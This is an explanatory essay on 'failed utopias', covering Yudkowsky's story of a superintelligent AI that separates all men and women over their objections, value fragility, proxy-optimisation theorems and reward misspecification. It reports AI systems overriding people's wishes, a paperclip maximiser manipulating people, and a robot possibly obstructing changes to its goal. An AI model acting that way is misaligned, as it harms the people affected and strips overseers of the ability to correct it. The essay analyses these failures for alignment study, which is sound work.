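# Failed utopias: how futures made safe and rich by AI could still lack what matters

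## What a failed utopia is, and the story that named it

A failed utopia is a future in which people are safe and rich, and which looks good by ordinary measures such as health, income and reported happiness, but which is much less valuable because it lacks something important. The idea comes up mostly in discussions of advanced artificial intelligence. An AI that could end disease, poverty and violence would also shape how people lived afterwards, and its designers might solve those problems but get the new way of life wrong. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what would have to be missing for a future to count as a failed utopia. Some point to contact with reality or conscious experience, others to purpose, self-government or correct moral beliefs. Still others think a safe, rich and happy world would be good enough without some of these.

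Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named the idea in a short story, "Failed Utopia #4-2". GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, lists the story's date as 21 January 2009, one day after his essay on the same theme, *Interpersonal Entanglement*. He wrote both as part of what he called fun theory, an attempt to work out what would make life worth living once people could have nearly anything.

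### The wish and the 107 precautions

Stephen Grass, a happily married man, wakes in a windowless stone cell where things fall too slowly. His old scars have faded, and a fingertip he lost to a knife years ago has grown back. His wedding ring is gone. The most beautiful woman he has ever seen sits in the corner, crying and protesting that she had nothing to do with it. Then a withered figure appears and explains the situation as a fable. A fool who was almost wise found a lamp with an infant genie in it. He knew the tales of wishes gone wrong, so he raised the genie and taught it before he asked for anything. The woman says more plainly that someone built a self-improving AI and made a mistake in the programming. When Stephen asks whether she is a robot, she says that she was born five minutes ago but is a person with feelings like his.

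The fool wished for people to be happy, because he thought this one wish contained all the others. He taught the young AI lessons about happiness from legend and experience, for instance that unearned wealth drags people down, that hard work raises them, and that love outlasts possessions. When the AI asked about shortcuts such as drugs, pleasant lies and lives arranged from outside, he ruled them out. He made it averse to lying, to arranging people's lives and, above all, to tampering with human minds and personalities. He took 107 precautions in all. The AI then matured over about three hours, sooner than he expected.

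It grew into a superintelligence, a system that far outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task, including science and engineering. Writers on failed utopias usually assume a superintelligence because, if its world lacks something, the reason is seldom that nobody could have supplied it.

The AI reverses ageing and stops it from returning. It puts guards in the air that prevent killing, and it lets bodies repair any lesser injury. People live in a mild, flowering country where they can gather food without effort. They thrive on cake and cookies, and they can feel more pleasure than before. But the AI provides no industry, fast travel or long-distance communication, so Stephen and his neighbours will have to rebuild science and technology. Presumably this is also meant to make them happy, given what the programmer taught the AI about hard work.

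It also takes something from almost everyone. The AI has concluded that men and women can make each other somewhat happy but never as happy as possible, because neither sex is close enough to what the other wants in a partner. Closing that gap would require altering people's minds, which the precautions rule out. So the AI has moved all the men to Mars and all the women to another world far away, and created a made-to-order partner for each person. Stephen's is the woman in the cell, one of a new kind of person that the AI calls verthandi. His wife Helen and daughter Lisa are alive and healthy, but he will not see them for decades. The AI tells him that by the time the men have built a ship that could reach Helen, she will no longer be waiting. Every man on Mars who has a daughter, a sister or a close female friend has suffered the same loss. The AI predicts that humanity will be considerably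 happier starting in about a week.

Stephen asks the AI to die. It replies that roughly 89.8% of humanity has now made the same request, and that one of its precautions will shut it down when the figure reaches 90%. Moments later it vanishes, but everything it has done stays in place. The door opens, and Stephen walks out under two small moons and is sick on the grass.

### What the precautions leave out

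The programmer gave the AI a goal and a list of ways it must not pursue that goal. An optimiser searches through everything it could do for whatever scores highest on some measure. It gives no weight to things the measure omits, so a powerful one will sacrifice any amount of them for a small gain in score. Each precaution removes some options from the search but doesn't change the measure. After 107 precautions, the AI still picked the highest-scoring option that remained, and the programmer had no idea what that option would be.

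His strictest precaution, which forbids the AI to alter people's minds, even helps to cause the disaster. A slight change in what Stephen and Helen wanted from each other might have made both of them happier and kept them married. Because the AI may not make that change, it gives each of them a new partner instead.

None of the 107 precautions forbids the AI to act over people's objections. The AI can predict every argument Stephen will make, and it even knows how people would have wanted the programmer to design it had they foreseen the consequences, but this knowledge doesn't affect its goal. When Stephen asks whether the list covers his telling it not to do this, the AI answers that the programmer understood that people can be wrong about what will make them happy.

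That was sensible. People do misjudge what will make them happy, and an AI that dropped every plan at the first complaint would be stuck with their mistakes. It would also let one objector block what everyone else wanted. But the programmer gave objections no weight apart from the 90% rule, which is a poor substitute for consent. The rule counts only requests for the AI's death, so people can't use it to say that they like their new health but want their families back. It also takes effect only after the AI has acted, and it switches off the AI without reversing anything, which removes the only agent that could have reunited the families.

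Stephen may well be wrong about his future happiness. The AI says he will be happier with his new partner, it has an aversion to lying, and nothing in the story suggests that it has miscalculated. He objects because he made promises to Helen and does not want to become a man who no longer cares about them. More information about happiness would not settle their disagreement, which is about whether happiness is the only thing worth securing.

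In *Losing the Future*, a page of online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state the general principle that the main reason to expect a particular feature of life in the distant future is that something wants it to be there. Evolution did not give humans the fastest possible neurons or the best possible blood, and Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason to think that other human features are the most efficient of their kind either. They have in mind an AI with no interest in human happiness. The story's AI does want people to be happy in a fairly wholesome way, and so they are, but it has no desire for them to keep their promises or their families. Yudkowsky has also defended a much stronger claim, value fragility, which holds that a future strongly optimised for almost the right values could be nearly worthless by the right ones.

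### The good that the story takes away

Yudkowsky wrote *Interpersonal Entanglement* to explain what would be wrong with giving everybody an ideal artificial partner. He starts from a chat-room joke that a volcano lair with catgirls would greatly raise living standards for most of humanity. He half seriously treats this as a minimum standard, so that any grand vision of the future that is less fun than the volcano lair should give way to it. He objects to the catgirls, his shorthand for romantic partners who have no consciousness. He argues that love is about as complicated as anything in human life, because it involves dealing with another mind, and sympathy ties each person's feelings to the other's, so that one winces when the other winces. If people took the same pleasure from a partner with no mind, something simpler would replace the most complex enjoyable thing that humans do.

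He grants that the problem is real. Men and women evolved under conflicting reproductive interests, and most members of each sex are not what most members of the other would ideally choose. He says the sexes differ in how often they want sex, and he expects similar mismatches on many other dimensions. He can easily imagine men settling one side of the galaxy and women the other, each with their tailored companions, and the idea makes him sad. He would rather see a few psychological nudges to both sexes, a kind of remedy the programmer in the story had banned. He bets that such nudges could remove 90% of the needless frustration for large numbers of people, while they went on loving partners who were not tailored to them.

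The story is a harder case than the essay because the verthandi are conscious. Stephen's verthandi is as frightened as he is and has wronged nobody. A man who loves her really does have another mind to deal with, so the objection to mindless partners doesn't apply. But an AI made her to suit him, he did not choose her, and he had already given his word to someone else. It is much less obvious that these facts would still matter after thirty contented years than that they matter on the first night.

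At the end of the essay, Yudkowsky says he would like humankind to stay together, at least for as far ahead as he can see, but admits he cannot argue that this wish should bind anyone who does not share it. Anyone who calls a happy world a failure faces the same difficulty, because they have to say by whose standard, or what standard, it fails.

### The parts of the definition

The definition of a failed utopia has five parts: security, abundance, apparent goodness, a missing good, and a standard by which it is missing.

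Security means that violence, disease and disaster no longer seriously threaten people's lives. Abundance means that material scarcity no longer decides how people live. Mars in the story has both, although its abundance consists of food, health and youth rather than manufactured goods.

Apparent goodness needs a more careful definition, because nothing on Mars looks good to Stephen. "Ordinary measures" here means what a statistical office or development agency would record, namely length of life, health, violent deaths, hunger, and how satisfied people say they are. If the AI's forecast is right, a survey of Mars a year after the separation would show the best results in history, though one on the first night would have found nearly nine people in ten asking for the AI's death. Such surveys are much better at recording how people are doing at the time than how they came to be there or what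 somebody took from them on the way.

A future is a failed utopia only if it lacks a good so important that its absence removes much of the future's value. Every possible world leaves out something that someone would have liked, and a lack of opera would not make a future a failed utopia unless opera matters far more than most people believe. The good may be missing from individual lives, as Stephen's marriage is, or from the society as a whole. Critics would say the latter of a world where people live pleasantly but have no say in how it runs.

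The last part, the standard, matters most in disputes, and much of the disagreement follows an old division in philosophy about what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. Derek Parfit gave the division its usual form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to hedonism, wellbeing consists in good experience and the absence of bad experience. According to the preference-satisfaction account, it consists in getting what one wants. According to objective-list accounts, certain things such as knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for people whether or not they enjoy them or want them.

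A hedonist would find little wrong with life on Mars, because the programmer asked for the right thing, the AI supplied it, and an unlimited run of good years outweighs one bad week. On the preference-satisfaction account, the answer depends on when the question is asked. Stephen wants Helen, so by his present wants he has suffered a catastrophe, but in ten years he may want the woman in the cell, and by those wants he will have what he wishes for. Anyone who holds this account therefore has to say which wants count when an AI has arranged the circumstances that form them. On an objective-list account, a life goes well if it contains certain goods. Most such lists include love and achievement, and Mars offers plenty of both. People who hold this account can call Mars a failure only if they add another good, such as loyalty or control over one's own life, and rate it highly enough to outweigh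 the rest.

Another standard is independent of wellbeing. One can hold that the AI wronged Stephen by breaking up his family without asking him, even if he is better off in every respect. Someone who thinks this may agree with the hedonist about how well life on Mars goes and still think that a decent world would not have come about that way.

### Absolute failure and shortfall

"Costs much of its value" has two readings, and people on different sides of these debates often mean different ones. An absolute failure is a future whose lives are not worth much. On most views, a civilisation of machines with no experiences at all would be an example. A shortfall is a future that may be wonderful to live in but is far below what was achievable, such as a world of free and happy people who never find out about some much greater good.

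*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, is almost entirely about futures that fall short of the best one feasible. They distinguish Surviving, the probability that humanity avoids a future of near-zero value this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid that. To measure the shortfall, they define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They call futures with at least 90% of that value near-best, or eutopia, and futures with at least half of it mostly-great.

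A percentage of value means little without a unit, so they define one using gambles. One future is twice as good as another if a 50% chance of getting it, with extinction in a few hundred years as the alternative, is exactly as good as getting the other for certain. A future with a tenth of the best feasible value would therefore be worth exchanging for any chance above one in ten of the best, with extinction again the alternative. Readers who find that exchange reckless will doubt that ordinary good futures score so low, and how low they score is disputed.

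The two quantities multiply, so the size of the shortfall matters a great deal to people who set priorities. Forethought, the research organisation that also published *No Easy Eutopia*, illustrates this in *Better Futures* with an 80% chance that humanity survives and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one if it does. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the maximum. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Improving surviving futures only from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain, since 0.8 × 0.125 is also 10%. If survival were 99% likely and surviving futures were worth 1%, making those futures as good as possible would gain almost 10,000 times as much as making survival certain. Forethought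 offers these figures as illustrations. They show how much depends on the estimate of Flourishing, but they are not evidence for any particular estimate.

In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one of the two authors comments that it is a mistake to think of a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value as barren or hollow. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could, but few people would call it barren.

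Yudkowsky was surprised when some readers defended the Mars of his story as a good outcome. But he also said in the discussion that he would probably press a button to swap the present world for that one, because people are dying now and the people on Mars would have longer to work on a better AI. So by "failed utopia" he meant that an AI able to create that world could have done far better, not that the world was an absolute failure.

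The objection that people in a supposed failed utopia would be happy is a good reply to the charge that it is an absolute failure, but it doesn't answer the charge that it falls short of what was possible. The opposite error, treating a shortfall as an absolute failure, is more dangerous. Someone convinced that a pleasant future holds a thousandth of the possible value may start to treat it as nearly as bad as extinction and accept large risks to avoid it, even though the shortfall is no reason to think the lives in it would be bad.

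### Extinction, dystopia and flawed realisation

In a failed utopia, people survive and are doing well by most accounts. Researchers who study the worst risks nevertheless often put some failed utopias in the same category as extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves explains why. She sets out four approaches to defining existential catastrophe. The simplest identifies it with human extinction. The other three also include outcomes that humanity survives, because some of those outcomes would be similarly bad and worry the people who analyse these risks at least as much. She finds that the arguments for preferring one definition to another are often far from conclusive.

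The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes in his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He defined them in relation to technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has come close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature.

| Bostrom's class | What happens | Where failed utopias come in |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Nobody is left to be safe or rich |
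| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A comfortable society that stopped developing could be a borderline case |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a form that is permanently and badly deficient | Most lasting failed utopias belong here |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them | A good society could decay into a failed utopia |

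Bostrom describes a flawed realisation as "dismally and irremediably flawed". A flaw is irremediable if nobody could feasibly fix it later, and dismal if it allows only a small part of the value that humanity could otherwise have realised. Because the comparison is with what was possible, a dismally flawed world could still be a delightful place to live. Bostrom acknowledges that placing a scenario in this class requires a value judgement. He also distinguishes a civilisation that never puts its mature technology to good use from one that makes a good start but is bound to degenerate. Most failed utopias are of the first kind, which he illustrates with a civilisation of machines that have replaced humans and lack consciousness.

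In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) divides existential catastrophes differently, into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. He describes unrecoverable dystopia as civilisation "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". On a plain reading, that description covers absolute failures but not a merely disappointing paradise, which Bostrom's definition includes. Two people can agree about every fact of a future and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe, because one uses Bostrom's definition and the other uses Ord's.

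A dystopia in the familiar sense is easy to tell from a failed utopia, because the people in it can see that something is wrong. The entry on dystopia at the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as the best-known fictional case and North Korea as a real one. Both are what Ord calls enforced dystopias, which some of the people living in them want and impose on the rest. He also describes undesired dystopias, which nobody wants, and desired dystopias, which most people want. Desired dystopias most resemble failed utopias, because people can want to live in either. But a desired dystopia has very little of value in it, while a failed utopia has a great deal, though much less than it could have had.

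A failed utopia is permanent, unlike a temporary setback. If a generation lost its sense of purpose after machines took over its work, then found new purposes, the experience would be painful but would do little harm to the long-run future. The loss becomes large when it lasts, and the usual reason to expect it to last is lock-in, a state in which institutions, values or AI systems make a society's basic direction very hard to change. Lock-in does not require force, because a society whose members don't want to change direction may be as firmly set in it as one whose rulers forbid change.

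By this test, the Mars of the story is an uncertain case. The AI has gone, and the men have science and unlimited years to use it. They can rebuild their technology, reach the women's world within decades and try to do better, perhaps with a safer AI. If they do, the separation will have been a cruel episode at the start of a long and good future, and Bostrom's term for a permanent deficiency will not apply. But the AI expects Helen to stop waiting well before the ships are ready, and Stephen already has an ideal companion. By the time the men can reunite the two halves of humanity, they may no longer see a reason to.

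## The argument that leaving out one value can empty the future

Yudkowsky thought the AI in his story had used its power poorly, but he did not think its Mars was worthless. Eight days after the story, he published *Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay about far worse mistakes. He argues that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it derive, reliably and in detail, from human morality, in which he includes the standards by which people criticise and revise their own values. An AI that cared about pleasure, love and knowledge but lacked one further value might fill the galaxy with something that in his view nobody should want.

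He would welcome a future very unlike the present, such as a galactic civilisation of beings whose pleasures he could not understand and whose life stories he could not follow, and he expects something of the kind if things go well. But he thinks such a civilisation will arise only if somebody's values favour it. If the future does not inherit human values, he expects it to be dull rather than strange.

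### From many values to an empty future

The argument starts from the claim that people value many different things for their own sake, and that no single goal, such as happiness, covers them all. Yudkowsky explains this variety by evolution. Natural selection favoured animals that sought things like food, sex and new information, because these helped them to leave offspring. Humans ended up wanting such things for their own sake, which is why they enjoy sex even when they use contraception.

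He then claims that other minds need not share these values, however intelligent they are. His usual illustration is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that judges every action by how many paperclips it leads to. It would judge a change of goal to be a mistake, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. People often reply that a superintelligence would notice how stupid the goal was and change it, but to do that it would need a standard like the one humans carry in their brains, and it has only its own.

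The remaining premise, which the story illustrated, is that a strong optimiser drives whatever its goal omits to an extreme.

These premises support the conclusion that if the goals that control the future omit some human value, the future will probably contain little of what that value favours. The future could still contain much of value overall, since the missing value might be a minor one. To conclude that the future would be empty, Yudkowsky needs a further premise, that losing certain single values ruins the worth of everything else. He states this outright and adds that only some losses would have this effect. He does not prove it, and says that a full defence would draw on three quarters of what he had written for the blog Overcoming Bias. In the essay he relies mainly on three imaginary minds.

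### Three minds that each lack one thing

One of the minds Yudkowsky imagines has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, by which he means the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds a single excellent experience and replays it forever, everywhere it can reach.

Another mind has the feelings people most enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels as if it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. Its life resembles life in Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experience on request.

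Yudkowsky's last case is a mind that values everything people value except experience itself. It makes real discoveries, but it isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. He admits he doesn't quite know whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him somewhat. He is more confident that a universe with nobody to witness it might as well not exist.

A survey of minds without boredom, or of minds with empty feelings, would show extraordinary satisfaction, so a world of either could look good by ordinary measures. Yudkowsky regards such worlds as absolute failures, not just shortfalls, and many readers will disagree. His view requires that replaying a good experience add almost nothing, whereas someone who thinks the experience is worth as much the millionth time as the first will value a million replays at a million times the original.

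### Why a mind without boredom would repeat itself

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom*, written earlier the same month, includes boredom, sympathy and consciousness on a short list of qualities. He thinks losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value.

Yudkowsky wants novelty in activities such as games and art, but not in everything people do. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing, which offers too few possibilities to vary and which more interesting activities depend on. Nor should anyone get bored with changing their beliefs in response to evidence. People do this in the same way each time, but it is so general that it leaves room for endlessly different lives. Games and art fall between these two levels. To a first approximation, an activity is novel if it can teach something that earlier insights did not cover. Playing the same level of a video game in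 slightly different colours teaches nothing new, so it counts as repetition.

A designer could give an AI a form of boredom and still lose what people value about boredom. A mind that treated every change in a pixel's shade as a new experience would never get bored, but by human standards it would do the same thing forever. A mind that got bored too easily would give up every game before learning to play it well, and its civilisation would seem needlessly chaotic to people.

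Some critics think nobody needs to build boredom into an AI, because any capable mind will develop it. An agent with a goal has to choose between exploring (trying unfamiliar options) and exploiting (using the best option it has found). If it never explored, it would miss better ways to reach its goal. Yudkowsky accepts that it will explore but denies that it will keep exploring, because exploring takes resources now and helps only if the agent later uses what it finds.

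Suppose that a mind has 1,000 days left and that its best pastime so far is worth 10 a day. A day spent on an untried pastime is worth nothing unless the new one turns out to be better. If the chance of finding one worth 11 is one in 50, a day of searching has an expected gain of about 20 (1/50 × 1 × 999) and gives up about 10, so the mind explores. Once it has tried the promising candidates and the chance has dropped to one in 200, the expected gain is about 5, which is less than the 10 it would give up, so it stops exploring. As the days run out, a discovery would have less time to add value, so the mind never has a reason to start again.

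Yudkowsky expects a paperclip maximiser to follow this pattern on a vast scale. It would do a lot of research at first, do less as the returns fell, and then keep making paperclips by the most efficient method it knew. Aliens with no taste for novelty might all play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever found, and leave the search for a better one to machines that feel nothing. Humans differ because they want a steady supply of new things for its own sake, even when exploring is no longer useful.

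The critics can answer that competition keeps the search going, because rivals change the environment, old methods stop working, and only minds that keep learning hold on to their power. But competition preserves curiosity only as far as it helps a mind win, and the part of a mind that searches need not be the part that has experiences. A failed utopia is also safe and rich by definition, so it may well have ended this competition.

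In the comments on *In Praise of Boredom*, one reader suspected that Yudkowsky had described his own taste rather than human taste in general. Plenty of people are happy to keep winning by the same approach year after year, and another reader mentioned people who still enjoy Mario Kart after thousands of games. A defender of the essay replied that such lives probably vary more than they seem to, and that the same people would find a truly static world unbearable. That is plausible for a world with no variation at all, but it doesn't show how much variety people need. A future with somewhat less variety than Yudkowsky would like could still be very good.

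### A worked example with two goods

A small example shows when leaving out a value destroys everything and when it does no harm. A planner has 100 units of resources to divide between two goods, x and y, such as pleasure and variety. The true value of the result is the square root of the product xy, so any amount of one good is worth nothing without some of the other.

Splitting the 100 units equally gives √(50 × 50) = 50, the best possible result. A planner whose goal includes only x puts all 100 units into x and gets √(100 × 0) = 0.

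The planner could instead care about both goods but weight them badly, maximising 0.99 ln x + 0.01 ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. The correct weights would be equal, because the true value is √(xy), whose logarithm is 0.5 ln x + 0.5 ln y. The planner's score is highest when one more unit would add the same amount to it whichever good the unit goes to, so 0.99/x = 0.01/y. The planner therefore puts 99 of its 100 units into x and 1 into y, for a true value of about 10. An even split would give 50, so the bad weights lose about four fifths of the achievable value, while leaving out y entirely would lose all of it.

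| What the planner maximises | x | y | Result if true value is √(xy) | Result if true value is x + y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ln x + 0.5 ln y | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.75 ln x + 0.25 ln y | 75 | 25 | 43 | 100 |
| 0.9 ln x + 0.1 ln y | 90 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| 0.99 ln x + 0.01 ln y | 99 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| x alone | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.51x + 0.49y | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The goal 0.51x + 0.49y includes both goods at nearly equal weight, yet it does as badly as leaving y out. A unit of x always scores slightly more than a unit of y, so the planner never chooses any y. The goal leaves out the fact that each good's value depends on having the other. A goal that included this dependence would still secure 60% of the possible value, even with badly wrong weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

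If the true value is x + y instead, every goal in the table achieves 100, and leaving out y loses no value. So Yudkowsky's three cases amount to claims that variety, contact with reality and consciousness combine with other goods more like a product than like a sum. This is easiest to accept for consciousness, because many people think a discovery benefits nobody if nobody experiences anything. It is more doubtful for variety, because a repeated pleasure could be worth less than a new one and still be worth something.

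A bad goal can also look good at first. Suppose the world starts with 20 units of x and 80 of y, and its true value is 40. A planner that maximizes only x first raises the true value to 50, when x and y are equal. If the planner continues, the true value falls to 40 when x reaches 80, to about 10 when x reaches 99, and to zero when no y is left.

### A theorem about incomplete goals

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a more general result. They describe the world by L attributes and assume that a person's utility is continuous and rises with each one. Attributes cannot all keep rising together because resources are scarce, and each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy goal whose score rises with some attributes but leaves out at least one. The robot then changes the world step by step until it reaches the highest possible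 proxy score, or raises the score without limit if there is no maximum.

If this process settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy ignores ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower an ignored attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, and score higher. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this may not be bad, because the lowest value may be tolerable.

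Their main theorem gives the conditions for a bad outcome. Pick any level of utility u, however low. Optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually bring the person down to u or below, on two conditions:

- For every choice of u, the states that are both feasible and at least as good as u form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u.
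- At least one ignored attribute has a low enough floor.

This holds whatever method the robot uses and whichever attributes the designer leaves out. Conversely, if the compactness condition fails, a robot could maximise some incomplete proxy while utility kept returning to a certain level.

The theorem does not require utility to be a product. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designer of a system that recommends online content cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. Users have finite attention, which the model represents by capping the sum of the squares of the attributes, so each further increase in an attribute uses up more of the capped total. The designer puts only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimizes this proxy, true utility rises for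 a while, levels off and then falls quickly. The designer is eventually worse off than at the start, whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

Leaving out y therefore did no harm to the sum x + y only because both goods had a constant price. If the limit is instead x² + y² = 100², the best total is about 141, with x and y each at about 71. Spending everything on x gives 100, so leaving out y now loses 29% of the value, which is a real shortfall but far from an empty future.

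The condition about floors matters for failed utopias. Some goods, perhaps including freedom from suffering, can get worse almost without limit, and the theorem gives real cause for alarm if an AI's goal omits one of them. But variety and contact with reality can only fall to zero. A strong optimiser that ignores them will probably reduce them to zero, yet the theorem doesn't show that what remains is worthless. That conclusion also requires the claim that goods multiply together, so that losing one entirely leaves no value. Moorhouse and MacAskill model value this way and conclude that most achievable value lies in a narrow range of outcomes.

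### Small errors, and differences between people

The theorem covers goals that ignore something completely. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an argument about small errors of any kind, called extremal Goodhart, in his essay *An even deeper atheism*. It is named after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people optimise for it.

A slightly wrong goal ranks the options that people normally consider much as the right goal would. But a powerful optimiser searches a far larger set of options, most of them unlike anything people have considered, and there the two rankings may be unrelated. If so, an option's scoring highest on the wrong goal gives no information about its true value, and one should expect it to be about as good as an option picked at random. A random arrangement of matter is worthless, so the optimiser's choice probably is too.

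Carlsmith does not consider this argument conclusive. It would need a much fuller account of when and why the two rankings differ. The outcome varies even in the two-goods example, where maximizing the logarithmic goal with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 still achieves most of the true value, but maximizing 0.51x + 0.49y achieves none of it.

Nothing in the argument is specific to machines, so Carlsmith asks whether it also applies between humans. Some of his friends would accept endlessly repeated bliss, or happy lives inside experience machines. If *Value is Fragile* is right, these friends' values would empty the future of value, even though they have human brains and upbringings.

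Moral theories similarly agree on ordinary cases but diverge at extremes. Carlsmith cites the writer Scott Alexander, who observes that nearly all of them recommend giving to charity and not stealing from the poor, because people developed them to fit such cases. But classical utilitarians would want a universe with as much bliss as possible, while negative utilitarians, who aim to reduce suffering, might prefer one with nobody in it. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree slightly about which pleasure is best, and each would then regard the other's ideal universe as a waste. Many people also care mostly about themselves and those close to them, which gives them another reason to want different futures.

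Carlsmith describes the idea that people would come to agree after enough reflection as a strong and convenient hypothesis that still lacks a defence. Without that hypothesis, the argument leads towards the absurd position that each person must fear a future run by anyone else, or even by a later self whose values had shifted slightly after a book or a love affair.

Carlsmith does not accept that position. He thinks many people with such power would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. He also suggests that if small differences between humans turn out not to be ruinous, this may help show which differences between humans and AIs would be. Small differences might not be ruinous partly because most people want others to get at least some of what they want. In the two-goods example, a person who wants x, but gives a quarter of the weight to other people's wish for y, still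 achieves 43 of the possible 50. An AI that cared about people's wishes in this way could be wrong about much else without emptying the future.

### Learned values and forgotten values

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, doubts this argument in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019). As Carlsmith notes, she points out that Yudkowsky's examples all involve a rather special kind of small difference, in which a value is missing entirely. Grace compares this with describing a face in words and forgetting to mention the nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many photographs of faces also makes mistakes, but its output usually still looks like a face. She guesses that values learned from examples would be wrong in this milder way.

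People who think value is fragile can reply that it is easier to produce a typical face than the most face-like image possible. When researchers search for the image that a trained classifier scores highest, they often get patterns that no person would recognise, because the search exploits the classifier's errors. Better training methods have reduced this problem but not removed it. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of goodness may therefore be safe if it does roughly what decent people do, but it may not be if it searches for the world with the highest goodness score.

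It is also unclear what counts as a small error. Two descriptions of a good life may seem almost identical to a human reader but differ greatly in the terms an AI uses to represent the world. In the two-goods example, 0.51x + 0.49y looks closer to an even balance than 0.9 ln x + 0.1 ln y, but gives a far worse result. Grace's objection is therefore strong against the claim that nearly any error would be fatal, but weaker against the claim that some errors would be and that people may not recognise them in advance.

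### Whether the argument needs one sudden, all-powerful AI

Grace also doubts that a single AI will abruptly take over the world with values that nobody can change. If AIs instead become a large part of how the world runs, while people keep modifying and replacing them, the result depends on how fast the AIs' errors push the future off course and how fast people correct those errors.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove results that support her. In these, the person can replace the robot's goal at regular intervals. If the robot may destroy resources for a trivial gain, the safest plan is to switch it off at once. But if it lowers an ignored attribute only when this helps to raise one in its goal, the person can start with the attributes that matter most to them at the time and change the goal when their priorities change. In the two-goods example, this would mean asking for more x when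 the split is 20 to 80 and stopping at 50 to 50. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and does not obstruct changes to its goal. If the robot can also hold every ignored attribute constant, repeated changes lead to the best possible state. That ability would be hard to build, because nobody has a full list of the attributes the robot should leave alone.

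Having many AIs instead of one does not by itself solve the problem, because a balance of power protects a value only if somebody with a share of the power holds that value. If ten planners have 10 units each and none of them values y, there will still be no y. Carlsmith imagines an ecosystem of AIs that maximise staples, thumbtacks and other office supplies, and asks how much better it would really be than a world of only paperclips.

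One of Carlsmith's readers thinks this argument can prove too much. If the arrival of powerful beings with other values were always bad for people, population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, since it reduces each person's share of influence. Yet the reader doubts that people would be better off, even in purely selfish terms, in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion. The reader grants that the comparison with population growth could fail if AIs were warlike, stood apart from human culture or formed a natural coalition against people.

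Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on people losing the ability or the wish to correct mistakes, not on how suddenly they lose it. A takeover could cause this in an afternoon, or it could happen over decades if AIs made more and more of the decisions and people stopped looking for anything to change. In the world of the replayed experience, for example, people wouldn't try to fix anything because they are never bored.

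### Knowing values and pursuing them

The omissions Yudkowsky describes are easiest to imagine if programmers have to write down an AI's goals by hand. Language models have made this less realistic because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. A current model can explain what many people would dislike about replaying one perfect moment forever. If an AI built on such a model left out boredom, unfamiliarity with the idea is unlikely to be the reason. This weakens the argument if it rests mainly on the claim that human values are too complicated for anyone to convey to a machine.

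An AI can know what people value without pursuing it, as the AI in Yudkowsky's story did. A paperclip maximiser might understand human morality well enough to manipulate people. Whether an AI acts on the values it understands depends on how its developers train it as well as on what it has read.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a mathematical example of how a small mistake in training could matter. The mistake is a reward that confuses instrumental goals, which are worth reaching only as a means to something else, with terminal goals, which are worth reaching for themselves. In the example, an agent that reaches the terminal goal receives a large reward, M, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Suppose that a mistaken reward also gives the agent M/20 for each step it spends at the instrumental goal. If M is 1,000 and each trip to the terminal goal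 takes 1,000 steps in all, that route averages about 1 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal averages 50. An agent that maximises its average reward will therefore stay at the instrumental goal and never reach the terminal one.

The people who rate an AI's behaviour could easily introduce this mistake, because they tend to praise useful steps as well as good results. An AI trained this way might, for instance, come to value people's approval more than the good that usually earns it. The example is much simpler than any real system, and language models may not maximise an average reward so single-mindedly. It shows that slightly confusing means with ends can be ruinous under strong optimisation, but it doesn't show how often training causes this confusion or how strongly future AIs will optimise.

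An AI's knowledge of human values could still help a great deal if its designers had it examine a proposed future for missing goods and report what it found. This would avoid an extreme search for the future that scores highest on the AI's own idea of goodness, which would expose the errors in that idea. People would still have to decide whether the missing goods mattered, and they disagree about that even in Yudkowsky's own cases.

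## Pleasant experience without reality, and progress that no one experiences

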